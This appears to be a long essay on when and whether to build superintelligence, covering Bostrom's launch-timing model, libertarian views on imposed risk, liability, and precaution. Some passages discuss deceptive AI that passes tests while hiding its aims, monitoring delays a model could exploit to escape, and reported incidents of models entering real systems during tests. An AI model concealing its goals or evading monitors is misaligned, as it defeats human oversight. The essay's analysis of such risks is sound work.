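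With testing, developers can launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, instead of setting a fixed date. This is the paper's most useful idea for whoever makes the decision, but it depends on dangerous systems failing tests more often than safe ones. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström discusses the danger that a misaligned superintelligence would understand its situation and hide its aims. Such a system could pass every test, and each pass would wrongly make its developers more confident.

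Finally, the death rate may change before the launch. Waiting becomes more dangerous if early AI systems make war or engineered disease more likely, and much safer if ordinary medicine starts to defeat ageing. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment that cuts age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. People could then perhaps wait 50 years for superintelligence at a smaller risk of death than they now face in ten years.

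Several readers thought the possibility of a life-extending treatment deserved more than a side calculation. The paper works out the effect of such a treatment in detail but never estimates how likely one is, although narrower AI might help to find it. The readers also asked about cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. If it works, someone who dies during a pause might still be revived later. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would be a good reason to wait longer. He thinks existing preservation methods may already be good enough, but almost nobody uses them, and longevity medicine has so far advanced slowly.

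### Who dies while the world waits

People have an average of 40 years left to live, but some have far more than others. Suppose the risk from launching starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. The best launch date is then four months away for someone with about 10 years to live, and 14 years away for someone with 70. Launching on the best date for the average person would be too late for many old people and would expose young people to more risk than they should accept.

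Bostrom adds that people in poverty or constant pain have less to lose and more to gain than comfortable people. He therefore considers prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone badly off. Since the old, the sick and the poor would generally benefit from an earlier launch, giving their interests extra weight makes the best launch date earlier.

The best launch date for advanced AI depends on who counts as badly off. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but years beyond that add little. A ten-year-old then has far more to lose from a failed launch than an 80-year-old has to gain from a successful one, so the best date is much later. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that now tend to come with it. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital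 patients aged 80 and over would give up at most a month of a remaining year to spend the rest of it in excellent health. Even in poor health, most of them valued the extra time highly, and they would presumably value it more if they were healthy.

The argument about the poor is weaker, because the model assumes that everyone gets the treatment. If only half of humanity got it, the average life expectancy after a safe launch would still be 720 years and the break-even risk 94 percent. But the other half would live no longer than they do now, so for them any risk would be a pure loss. Someone who wants to hurry for the sake of the world's poorest people needs a reason to think the treatment will reach them, since new medicines have often taken years to reach the poor.

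### Do people care only about the living?

Many critics think the paper's answer depends on its choice of whose lives to count. One compared its outlook to that of a person who would kill anyone to stay alive, and pointed out that earlier generations could have reasoned the same way. If people in 1400 had accepted a large risk of extinction for a chance at very long lives, and humanity had died out, nobody now alive would have been born.

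The comparison with a murderer is unfair, because the view gives equal weight to the interests of all eight billion people now alive. Some people hold it for altruistic reasons, because they think helping people who already exist is more important than creating new happy people. But the view leaves out the people who would have lived later, as the example of 1400 shows. If humanity had ended then, most people would think something terrible had happened, even if the gamble had been good for those who took it.

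The calculation leaves out the interests of unborn people, and it also leaves out living people's wishes about what happens after they die. Many of them want humanity to continue. Häggström, a mathematician who says Bostrom greatly influenced his views on AI, makes this omission one of his main complaints. Bostrom discusses people's concern for each other, but argues that an old person's wish to protect her grandchildren roughly cancels out younger people's wish to save their parents. Häggström replies that this covers only relatives and friends who are already alive, while he also cares about later generations. He thinks most ordinary people would reject even a 1 percent risk of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He cites no survey, and people do accept operations with risks of that size, but he is surely right that few would accept a 50 percent risk.

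Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as a complete guide. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible moral outlook, so its implications are worth working out. He also argued that governments act more as if they cared only about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might live in the future. They spend far more on services for today's voters than on preventing climate change, and leave large debts to their successors.

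Critics answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. One suggested asking politicians how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died. Almost all would presumably call it a catastrophe, although on Bostrom's calculation nothing would be lost.

Barnett welcomed the paper and said he would go further than Bostrom. He argued that falling birth rates and weak climate policies show how little most people care about the distant future compared with their own families. He thought a pause would probably do grave harm to billions of living people by delaying cures, and that those who worry about AI avoid facing this. He also defended Bostrom against readers who quoted the 97 percent figure as if it were a recommendation. He admits that his case for acceleration largely depends on the risk being low, so he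 and Christiano could accept the whole model and still want opposite policies.

One critic objected to the word "harm", arguing that the disease kills the patient and the regulator merely fails to prevent the death. Barnett replied with the example of a gunman who holds a gun to a surgeon's head to stop an operation. The gunman plainly harms the patient, and Barnett thinks a government that forbids companies to develop cures does the same. But we would judge the gunman differently if the operation had a one in five chance of killing everyone in the hospital. Whether we call the deaths from delay a harm or a lost benefit, we still have to compare them with the deaths that delay might prevent.

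Even a little concern for future people justifies a much longer delay. Suppose people now alive would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come after them. With an initial risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, they could wait almost 20 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would drop from 19 percent to about 6 percent. Life expectancy changes rather slowly around the launch date that maximizes it, so a fairly small sacrifice makes the launch much safer, and I expect most parents would accept it.

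### Footnote 21

In his first model, Bostrom treats the risk as a chance that everyone dies, but in footnote 21 he adds that it could also represent the expected fraction of humanity that a launch would kill. One reader thought this undermined the whole argument. If only expected years of life count, a 97 percent chance of killing everyone is equivalent to certainly killing 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous. Yet for anyone who cares at all about humanity's future, the first is worse, because the second leaves survivors who could have children.

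Bostrom replied that the first model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not that the risk is acceptable. The later models consider more factors, but he says even those do not support any particular policy. He added that deliberately killing a random part of the population may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to progress is not, even if the expected results are the same. Some people also object to very unequal outcomes, which the second deal guarantees.

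These replies explain why the two deals might differ morally, but they rely on principles that none of his models include. The objection also applies to the more cautious versions. A launch at a 19 percent risk has the same expected death toll as one that is certain to kill 1.5 billion people. Showing that the average person can expect to live longer isn't enough to defend that launch.

The calculation also gives failure a value of zero, which treats a quick death as the worst possible outcome. Several readers pointed out that a small group in control of a superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude, or worse. Technology that could keep people young for centuries could also prolong their suffering for that long. If such outcomes are at all likely, people should wait until the risk is lower than the formula recommends.

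### From a model to a slogan

Other readers predicted that people would quote the paper's best lines without its assumptions. Bostrom called this plausible and said it happens with much of his work, but that he has no particular talent for staying "on message". Häggström considers this irresponsible. He calls the paper a motte-and-bailey, a tactic where someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when criticized. The bold claim is that humanity should hurry, and the modest one is that a certain moral view implies this. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and consider future generations later. He also fears that powerful people, including Amodei, will treat the paper as permission to press on without everyone else's consent.

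Many of the paper's cases call for waiting several years, so Häggström oversimplifies when he describes its conclusion as mostly in favour of rushing ahead. But the abstract opens with the surgery analogy, and a reader who stops there will think the case for speed is much stronger than the calculations support.

Other writers have repeated these lines. *…it will actually be possible to cure most human disease* quotes the surgery analogy, including its condition, as the outlook of someone unwilling to sacrifice people who are dying now for people who may never exist. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) uses "if no one builds it, everyone dies" to argue against a pause. The slogan compares building superintelligence with never building it, so it counts against a pause only if the pause would last more or less forever. wolajacy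 argues that it would, because investors would leave and be hard to win back, but Bostrom's calculation doesn't support this forecast about markets.

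## Whether freedom to innovate covers risks imposed on others

Bostrom's surgery analogy treats humanity as a single patient who weighs the odds and agrees to the operation. But advanced AI would put eight billion people at risk, and its developers have not asked for their consent. A libertarian would not let a surgeon operate on an unwilling adult, however good the odds. So a calculation under which a 97 percent risk is acceptable cannot by itself justify launching advanced AI to anyone who takes consent seriously.

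Freedom to innovate clearly allows inventors to risk their own lives but not to attack other people. Developing advanced AI is harder to classify, because the developers intend no harm but may kill people who never agreed to the risk. Libertarians have argued about such activities for half a century, mostly in connection with pollution, and have reached very different conclusions.

### Nozick's missing line

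In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) describes a person's rights as a boundary that others may not cross without consent. In chapter 4, he considers letting people cross it if they pay full compensation, which is enough to leave the victim no worse off.

One of the problems he finds with this is fear. Someone who hears that a neighbour collected $2,000 for a broken arm may think the neighbour lucky, but someone who is told "I may break your arm next month, and if I do I will pay you $2,000" will spend the month afraid. The attacker could pay his victim for the fear as well as the arm, but nobody would pay the other people who were frightened and never attacked. There may also be injuries that no payment could fully compensate. A law that permits an act only if the victim is fully compensated effectively forbids acts that cause such injuries.

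Forbidding every act that harms others or puts them at risk without their consent would be intolerable too. People would be punished for pure accidents, and they often can't ask permission because they don't know whom they might hurt. Mining and railways endanger passers-by as much as a game of Russian roulette with enough empty chambers, yet hardly anyone wants to ban them.

Nozick looks for a line between acceptable and unacceptable risks. One way to draw it is to set a limit on expected harm, the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Libertarians who follow Locke hold that stealing even a penny violates a right, so the limit could be no higher than a penny's worth of harm. If a life is worth $10 million, a one in a billion chance of killing someone reaches that limit, which would rule out most car journeys. Nozick finds it "difficult to imagine a principled way" to draw the line.

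Without one, he considers three ways to treat a risky act:

- forbid it, and punish it even if nobody gets hurt;
- allow it if whoever does it compensates the people actually harmed;
- allow it if whoever does it compensates everyone exposed to the risk.

The second option is the cheapest to run, but it cannot compensate people who are killed. Nozick suggests that people could sell, while still alive, the right to the money due on their deaths, and that a company could buy many such rights. This would not work for extinction, because no one would be left to pay or collect.

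His own proposal is to prohibit some risky acts and compensate the people who lose by the prohibition. An epileptic might drive all his life without hurting anyone. If others forbid him to drive for their own safety, they should help pay for his taxis, because being unable to drive in a society built around cars puts him at a serious disadvantage compared with most people. But people owe nothing to a man they stop from playing Russian roulette on them. And if a factory's neighbours forbid an especially dangerous process, they don't owe the owner for his lost profits, since he can make a living in other ways.

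An AI company resembles the factory owner more than the epileptic. If a government forbade it to train a superintelligence, it could still sell its existing models, so on Nozick's principle the public would owe it little or no compensation. The company might reply that it is only writing software, as millions of people do. Nozick saw that one can likewise describe Russian roulette as "having fun" and the dangerous process as "earning a living", but he never found a rule for choosing the right description. He admitted he was not completely comfortable using a principle with so many details missing.

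Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, called Nozick's solution "radically mistaken" and thought its failure showed the limits of reasoning from a state of nature, an imagined society without a government. Nozick saw that many acts, each too safe to worry anyone, can add up to a serious danger, and that such a society has no central authority to decide which of them to allow. This matters for AI because companies release one model after another. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said he would accept a 2 percent chance of extinction from continued AI development. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, warns against applying such a figure separately to each release. At 2 percent each, 35 releases would make extinction more likely than survival.

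### Rights without exceptions, and rights that give way

People associate Lockean rights with laissez-faire because these rights protect owners from the government. But Railton (1985) argues in *Locke, Stock, and Peril* that they look very different when applied to pollution, because they also protect neighbours from owners. If nobody may put anything onto another person's land or into another person's lungs without permission, most industry has to stop. The Niskanen Center's *Taking Locke Seriously* points out that Locke himself included a duty not to harm other people's bodies.

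Friedman (1995), in *The Machinery of Freedom*, uses absurd cases to make a similar argument against fellow libertarians. If property rights were absolute, nobody could strike a match or breathe out without the neighbours' permission, because light and carbon dioxide would reach their land. The owner of a small plane would need permission from everyone within a thousand miles, since he might fall asleep and crash through any of their roofs. If a man points a revolver at your head with one bullet in six chambers, you may knock it out of his hand, and an absolute right against coercion would apply just as fully if the revolver had a million chambers. Libertarians can avoid these results by counting only significant violations, but then someone has to decide which violations are significant. Friedman thinks this means judging rules by their results.

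If an asteroid were about to kill everyone, and the only way to stop it were to steal a $100 device, Friedman would steal it. He can't defend the theft as a way to reduce coercion, because an asteroid coerces nobody. So a follower of Friedman can't reject a restriction on AI merely because it is coercive, if it would prevent a comparable disaster. The follower could still doubt that governments would use the power well. Friedman can imagine a war in which conscription would be justified, but he opposes giving the state that power because he expects the state to use it mostly when it shouldn't. Someone could accept that prediction about conscription without accepting a similar one about AI restrictions.

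In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, McCarthy (1997) argues that everyone has a right not to have others impose risks on them, but that rights are not absolute. If you are on holiday and your neighbour suddenly needs some of your medicine to survive, he may take it even though you have a right to it, but he must compensate you afterwards. Similarly, McCarthy thinks others may infringe your right against risk when the good they do sufficiently outweighs the burden on you. He measures that burden by multiplying the harm by its probability, so a Sunday drive that exposes a man living by the road to a one in a million chance of death needs very little to justify it.

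A critic could object that playing million-chamber roulette on the same man, for the same amount of pleasure, seems wrong even though the risk is identical. McCarthy replies that people who see a difference are probably reacting to the player's intentions, and that a theory of rights can take intentions into account.

AI companies don't intend to kill anyone, so on this theory, whether they may impose the risk depends on the benefits. A 1 percent chance of death is ten thousand times the burden the Sunday driver imposes, but unlike the roulette player's target, the people at risk from AI might gain centuries of life. Bostrom's comparison of expected gains and losses therefore matters again, but the gains must now be more than slightly larger than the losses. McCarthy also leaves open whether some burdens are too great for any benefit to justify.

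### Rothbard's demand for proof

By contrast, Murray Rothbard (1982), an economist who wanted to replace the state with private courts and police, argues in *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* that people may use force only against someone who has begun an overt act of aggression. For example, you may shoot a man who points a gun at you, but not one who frowns at you from across the street, however frightened you are. Rothbard quotes the legal scholar Randy Barnett, who says that the act "must be more than 'risky'" and that the person must intend a crime.

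Rothbard then demands proof beyond a reasonable doubt that the defendant caused the victim's injury. He says statistics, such as higher rates of lung cancer among smokers, cannot establish legal guilt. He also rejects every safety law that applies before harm occurs. He considers building codes aggression against innocent people because they burden builders whose houses never fall down.

Rothbard answers the objection that this leaves everyone exposed by arguing that the law can only move risk around, not reduce it overall. If people must wait for an attack to begin before they use force, each person is in more danger from attackers but in less danger from nervous people who mistake them for one. He also thinks risk is subjective, so he would reject any attempt to add up expected deaths across a population. But the claim that the law only moves risk around is hard to believe of a building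 code, which can save many of the people inside a building without putting anyone else in danger.

Rothbard's rules would exclude licences, compulsory safety tests and pauses for AI. Only victims or their heirs could sue, and they would often have to sue the user, because Rothbard holds drivers rather than carmakers responsible for exhaust fumes. A critic writing for Econlib says these restrictions on lawsuits destroy in practice the absolute right against pollution that Rothbard claims to defend. They would also destroy in practice the right not to be killed by an AI, since the required proof might not exist until the disaster happened.

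One of Rothbard's examples points to an exception. A man defending himself against an attacker shoots wildly and hits a bystander. Rothbard says the bystander, given time, would have had the right to shoot the man first, even though he meant the bystander no harm. So people may sometimes use force to prevent an imminent accident. Yudkowsky and Soares think a company about to complete a superintelligence is much like the wild shooter, but they haven't proved this beyond a reasonable doubt, as Rothbard would require.

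### Can liability do the work?

Libertarians who dislike rules set in advance usually rely on courts to make people pay for the harm they cause. Friedman explains why this often works better than requiring permission. If a factory's smoke bothers three thousand people, any one of them could block a deal to buy their consent, so Friedman would let the factory run and pay damages. Someone who expects to pay for accidents also has a reason to prevent them, and usually knows more than an official about how to do it.

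This remedy fails if the damage is too large. Suppose a company releases a system with a 1 percent chance of killing all eight billion people, which amounts to 80 million expected deaths. At $10 million a life, roughly the figure American regulators use, the expected harm is $800 trillion, about seven times what the world produces in a year. If the company is worth $1 trillion, the most it can expect to lose is 1 percent of that, or $10 billion. Even this small incentive would come from the company's own destruction rather than from the law, because nobody would be left to sue.

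Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants to make it easier for people harmed by advanced AI to win compensation. Under current American law, according to his summary *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, victims must generally prove negligence. That is difficult when even the developers do not understand why a model acted as it did. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposes applying strict liability to the most advanced AI, as the law already does for abnormally dangerous activities. Someone who uses dynamite or keeps a pet tiger must pay for the injuries it causes, even after taking every reasonable precaution.

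Strict liability alone doesn't help with extinction, which no court could deal with afterward. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil therefore proposes extra damages after smaller accidents, so that companies pay early for such risks. As an invented example, suppose releasing a certain model carries a one in ten million chance of killing everyone, and one such release in ten causes a smaller accident that ends in court. The extinction risk comes to 800 expected deaths per release, or $8 billion at $10 million per death. If courts add $80 billion to the damages for each smaller accident, companies have reason to treat each release as costing them $8 billion.

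Few companies could pay that, so Weil would also make them buy insurance. Harvard Law School's announcement of a talk he gave, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), describes an insurance requirement that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities. The two proposals depend on each other. An insurer would never have to pay a claim for extinction, so it would have no reason to charge for that risk. But if it might owe $80 billion after a smaller accident, it would want to inspect the model before insuring it.

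The plan has several weaknesses. The court in the example would have to know that the risk was one in ten million, but experts' estimates of such risks differ by factors of thousands. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the victim's own compensation. If the smaller accident did $100 million of damage, the award in the example would be 800 times that amount. Insurers may also refuse to take part. When American companies wanted to build nuclear power stations in the 1950s, private insurers would cover only $60 million per plant. Congress then limited total liability to $560 million and promised to pay most of it.

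Weil acknowledges that companies might learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe much less likely. The public would then also lose the warnings those accidents provide. He would allow the extra damages only where the cheapest ways to prevent the smaller harm would tend to reduce the larger risk too. This helps if a model that hacks hospitals and a model that seizes power go wrong for the same reason, but not if the first serious accident kills everyone, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

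Three other writers on AI governance, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, think liability should mostly fill gaps until regulators can take over. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees, arguing that liability directly addresses the basic problem that developers endanger others. A libertarian may like his plan because it leaves companies free to choose their own precautions. But the plan makes insurance compulsory, which is still a rule imposed in advance. If no insurer will cover a model, the company is not allowed to build it, so insurers in effect issue licences. Rothbard would reject this requirement as firmly as he rejects building codes.

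### Asking eight billion people

If nobody can pay for the harm afterwards, the alternative is to get people's agreement beforehand. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would refuse, but the driver would have given them the choice. Häggström wrote this in August 2025, when Sam Altman was deciding whether to release GPT-5, and complained that Altman had asked almost none of the people whose lives he might be risking. OpenAI released the model that month without a catastrophe, but that doesn't show that the decision was wise.

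Häggström wants collective consent, given through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He does not think every person should have a veto. Patients can refuse a treatment under informed consent, but the same right applied to large engineering projects would let any one person stop a railway or a power station, and the progress that made people richer would end.

More than 100,000 people, including Hinton, signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". The public could therefore refuse a system that scientists considered safe. But the statement doesn't explain how to measure public support, or which country's public counts.

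That support may well be missing in the West. Häggström cites reports from 2023 and 2025 on American and British opinion as signs of a silent majority for slowing the race to superintelligence. People who want to slow down may not want a ban, just as someone can think cars go too fast without wanting to abolish them. Western opinion is also weak evidence of what people elsewhere want. An American vote to stop or to proceed would decide the matter for billions of people who could not vote.

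Defenders of AI development reply that people already impose risks on each other without asking, for instance by driving. The philosopher Charles Fried defended this as a fair trade, in which each person accepts a small risk from others in return for the right to impose the same risk on them. Nozick pointed out that the trade is unfair to children who die before they are old enough to drive. It fits AI even less well, because only a handful of companies can impose the risk, though many other people may share the benefits. The risks also differ in size. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, so a single 1 percent chance of extinction has the same expected death toll as more than sixty years of driving. *Imposed Risk Controversies*, a 1982 article in the Cato Journal, does not count the dangers of using a road as imposed, since road users choose to be there. And most countries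 require drivers to have a licence and insurance, so the comparison with driving is also a reason to regulate AI.

Vaccines are a slightly better comparison. Most endanger only the person who takes them, but the weakened virus in oral polio vaccine can spread and very occasionally paralyses someone who never had the vaccine. Health authorities accept this risk because polio was far worse. They also tested the vaccine first and could stop using it, whereas nobody can promise that we could test a superintelligence first or stop using it.

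Barnett also replied, with his example of the gunman and the surgeon, that blocking a cure harms people who never agreed to it. A dying woman can accept the danger of a new drug for herself, but not for her neighbours. If a government stopped work on the drug for their safety, she would be owed nothing under Nozick's principle, because nobody else would have the cure either. That seems harsh if the drug would have saved her. A government that slowed AI for everyone's safety could reasonably do more than Nozick requires, for example by paying for research on ageing that uses less dangerous tools.

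Libertarians also object to settling the question by vote, since a majority has no right to ban a harmless activity just because it dislikes it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, Nozick still held in 2001 that society should force people only to respect negative rights. This view protects AI companies from being banned merely because they are unpopular, but it also prevents a majority from accepting a deadly risk on everyone's behalf. If 60 percent of people voted to build a superintelligence, the other 40 percent would still not have agreed to the risk.

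### Where this leaves regulation

The positions differ mainly in what someone must show before using force against a risk.

| Position | What it implies for dangerous AI | What the answer turns on |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute right against risk | Requires a ban unless everyone at risk consents | Whether there is any risk to others |
| Nozick | Permits a ban, with compensation for people it seriously disadvantages | How grave the risk is, and what else developers can do |
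| McCarthy | Permits limits unless the benefits sufficiently outweigh the risk | The size of the risk and the benefits |
| Friedman | Permits limits that have better results than freedom | The size of the risk, and how governments would use the power |
| Weil's liability plan | Permits development by companies that carry enough insurance | Whether smaller accidents come first and share a cause with the large one |
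| Rothbard | Forbids all rules in advance | Whether anyone can prove an imminent threat beyond a reasonable doubt |

The position in the first row is unworkable because it would ban even breathing. For libertarians who accept a minimal state, state intervention may be required, not just permitted. They think the state exists to protect people from force, theft and fraud, so if they conclude that training a certain system violates other people's rights, a state that does nothing about it is failing at its main job.

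By the same reasoning, the state has no general power over AI. Rothbard's example is a man who loses business because a competitor sells a better razor blade, and most libertarians agree that the competitor has violated nobody's rights. They would say the same of a company whose AI takes people's jobs.

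## Whether to learn by building or to wait for evidence

Most libertarians would accept some restriction on AI if they thought the risk was large enough, so it is important to find out how large it is. Accelerationists generally expect to find out by building systems, watching what goes wrong and fixing it. Advocates of caution want good evidence of safety before anyone builds the systems that could do the most harm.

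### Weak and strong precaution

At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments adopted a weak version of the precautionary principle. Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. Few accelerationists would object to this, since it rules out only one bad excuse for inaction and still lets a government decide that a measure isn't worth its cost.

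In January 1998 a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a much stronger statement. It covers even small threats of harm to health or the environment, has no test of cost-effectiveness, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. Under such a rule an AI company would have to show that a new model was safe before training it, and nobody currently knows how to do that for a superintelligence.

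The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. Banning the insecticide DDT removes a threat to wildlife but lets malaria spread where there is no good substitute. Giving up nuclear power avoids a meltdown but may mean burning more coal, which pollutes the air. A government that holds back AI may be withholding a cure for cancer, and it can't prove otherwise. Sunstein thinks people find guidance in the principle only because they notice some dangers and overlook others. A meltdown is easier to picture than a slightly higher rate of lung disease, and people mind a new loss more than missing out on a benefit they never had.

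Sunstein would repair the principle by limiting it to harms that are catastrophic or irreversible. If officials can't estimate the probabilities, and the worst outcome of one option is far worse than the worst outcomes of the others, they have reason to avoid that option, provided they don't have to give up too much to do so. If a harm is irreversible, it is worth giving something up to keep the choice open until people know more, as an investor pays for the option to buy shares later. This version provides some guidance on AI, because people who wait can still build a superintelligence later, but no one can reverse extinction. Sunstein also recognises, however, that both sides face irreversible losses. A patient who dies during a pause can't be brought back, so someone still has to compare how much each choice puts at stake.

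### The proactionary principle

More wrote his proactionary principle as a direct answer to precaution, after an online meeting that the Extropy Institute held in 2004 to oppose a report by Kass's bioethics council. It starts from the claim that the freedom to innovate is valuable to humanity, so the burden of proof falls on whoever proposes a restriction. The version of 2005 also asks decision makers to:

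- judge risks by the available science and an open forecasting procedure, whatever the public happens to fear;
- count the benefits that a restriction would prevent, as well as the harms;
- deal with known and proven threats before hypothetical ones;
- treat risks from technology on the same basis as natural risks;
- consider restricting an activity only if its possible harm is both severe and significantly probable, and then in proportion to that harm;
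- give priority to immediate threats over distant ones, and to irreversible harms over passing ones;
- arrange to review the decision once conditions may have changed.

Like Thierer's conditions for precaution, these clauses of More's principle leave room for dispute about AI. Someone who shares Hinton's estimate of the risk could cite the clauses on severity and irreversibility to defend limiting the most capable systems, so the principle is more compatible with regulation than its reputation suggests.

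The burden of proof matters more. Nobody can currently prove that a superintelligence would be safe or that it would be deadly, so the Wingspread rule forbids building one and More's rule allows it. Neither result depends on what people have learned about AI.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave a fuller defence of trial and error in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that the same things usually bring both danger and safety. Jogging raises the risk of a heart attack during the run but lowers it overall, so someone who refused to run until doctors proved it harmless would end up less safe. In the same way, a society that permits no trial without a guarantee against error gives up the safety it would have discovered by trying.

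Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, which means predicting a danger and preventing it, from resilience, which also covers dangers that nobody predicted. Anticipation works well when people know what is coming. When they don't, they are likely to spend money defending against the wrong thing, and he thought they would do better to build up wealth, knowledge and other resources that help with almost any misfortune. He wanted independent people to run many small trials, so that society would accept small dangers to avoid large ones. His argument, like Hayek's, works less well for a few enormous AI training runs.

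### When mistakes come too late to help

People learn from a mistake only if they survive it, notice it and can still correct it.

*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes the first full-scale American test of a thermonuclear bomb, in 1954. Its designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that most of the lithium in the bomb would barely react. The fallout killed many people and seriously exposed more than a thousand to radiation, but the designers survived, found the mistake and allowed for it in later bombs. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists had needed to know whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, which they couldn't safely test. They calculated that it couldn't, and they were right. Since expert calculation was right about the atmosphere but wrong about the lithium, relying on theory alone to make a superintelligence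 safe seems risky.

The cancers that asbestos causes typically appear decades after exposure, and by then builders had put it into millions of homes. AI companies should notice problems sooner because they record so much of what their models do, but they have to search an enormous number of records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions on which Claude models got into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly connected them to the real internet. One of these incidents happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August because its first search had overlooked some of the relevant records. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious. The seven-month delay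 did little damage, but a model trying to escape could have exploited it.

Some mistakes are impossible to undo even when they are obvious. In 1935 Australians released about a hundred cane toads to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles, and Australia now probably has more than 200 million toads. Similarly, a company that publishes an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, can't recall them once people have made copies.

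David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Some doctors warned against leaded petrol in the 1920s, but there was no strong evidence that ordinary exposure harmed children until around the 1970s. By then, the industry had long been designing its engines and refineries around leaded petrol. The last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021.

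Either side can use the Collingridge dilemma, since one can stress how little people know about a technology early on and the other how little they can do about it later. Collingridge advised keeping decisions easy to reverse, for example by choosing technologies that are cheap to change. A hospital following this advice might use AI for diagnosis but keep enough trained staff to manage without it. MIRI warns that shutting down advanced AI will become more costly as the economy comes to depend on it, and that it may soon be too late to keep critical infrastructure independent of it.

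### Only one attempt?

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that nobody would get a second try with the first AI system able to overpower humanity. They compare building it to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't bring back for repairs.

Practice on weaker systems might not help much. MIRI compares testing a weak AI to giving someone power in a board game while they know you are watching, which reveals nothing about how they would use real power. Researchers could develop a theory of how a system will behave once it has a real chance to take over, but they could test the theory properly only by giving the system that chance.

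How much people can learn from weaker systems depends on whether untrustworthy ones slip up and whether developers recognise it when they do. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a system is behaving well only until it has an opportunity to do otherwise. If such a system would pass every test, as a trustworthy one would, then a thousand passes leave the chance at 20 percent. If it would reveal this in 1 percent of tests, and the tests are independent, 300 consecutive passes lower the chance to about 1 percent.

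Christiano gave one of the best replies in 2022. He accepts that people may have to get the first critical attempt right, but thinks Yudkowsky tends to move from this to the separate claim that earlier experiments and failures can teach us little. Researchers can study deception and flawed training in systems too weak to do serious damage. If capabilities grow gradually, the last system that could not take over will closely resemble the first one that could. Weaker systems should also be worse at lying, so developers should catch some of them.

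MIRI also expects AI's first attempts at deception to be clumsy, but fears they will convince people that deceptive AI is nothing to worry about. It adds that developers who train a model to stop having dangerous thoughts may only hide those thoughts. Gradual progress gives people a chance to learn, but they still have to interpret what they see correctly and have enough time to act on it. If systems went from clearly too weak to clearly too strong in three months, researchers might manage only a few rounds of experiments. Bostrom's "safety windfall" also requires enough time between those two points.

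### How a speed limit combines both ways of learning

Developers can learn about a technology by scaling it up, and also by waiting, since some side effects take years to appear. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) presents a mathematical model that includes both kinds of learning. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody knows which at the start. In each period a developer decides how far to scale it up, and can never scale it back down. The further it is scaled up, the more society gains if it is beneficial and the more society loses if it is harmful.

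An invented example, much simpler than their model, shows why this choice is difficult. At full scale, a technology is worth $10 billion a year to society if it is beneficial and costs $30 billion a year if it is harmful. There is a 20 percent chance that it is harmful. At a tenth of full scale, the gain or loss is a tenth as large. After the first year, society goes to full scale unless it has learned that the technology is harmful. The table shows society's average gain over ten years.

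| What society does in the first year | If waiting or use reveals the truth | If only use reveals the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Full scale | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Nothing | $72 billion | $18 billion |
| A tenth of full scale | $67 billion | $67 billion |

Starting at full scale produces an average gain of $2 billion a year, but society can't stop afterward. Waiting is the best plan if society will learn the truth just by waiting and the worst if it won't, while a small trial does well in both cases. If society could withdraw the technology after a bad first year, starting at full scale would be the best plan, with an average gain of $74 billion. The only reason to hold back in this example is therefore that full-scale deployment can't be reversed.

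The developer's incentives may be different. Suppose it receives all the gains but bears only a tenth of the harm. Going to full scale at once is then worth $74 billion to it, compared with $72 billion for starting with a small trial, so it will skip the trial unless someone stops it.

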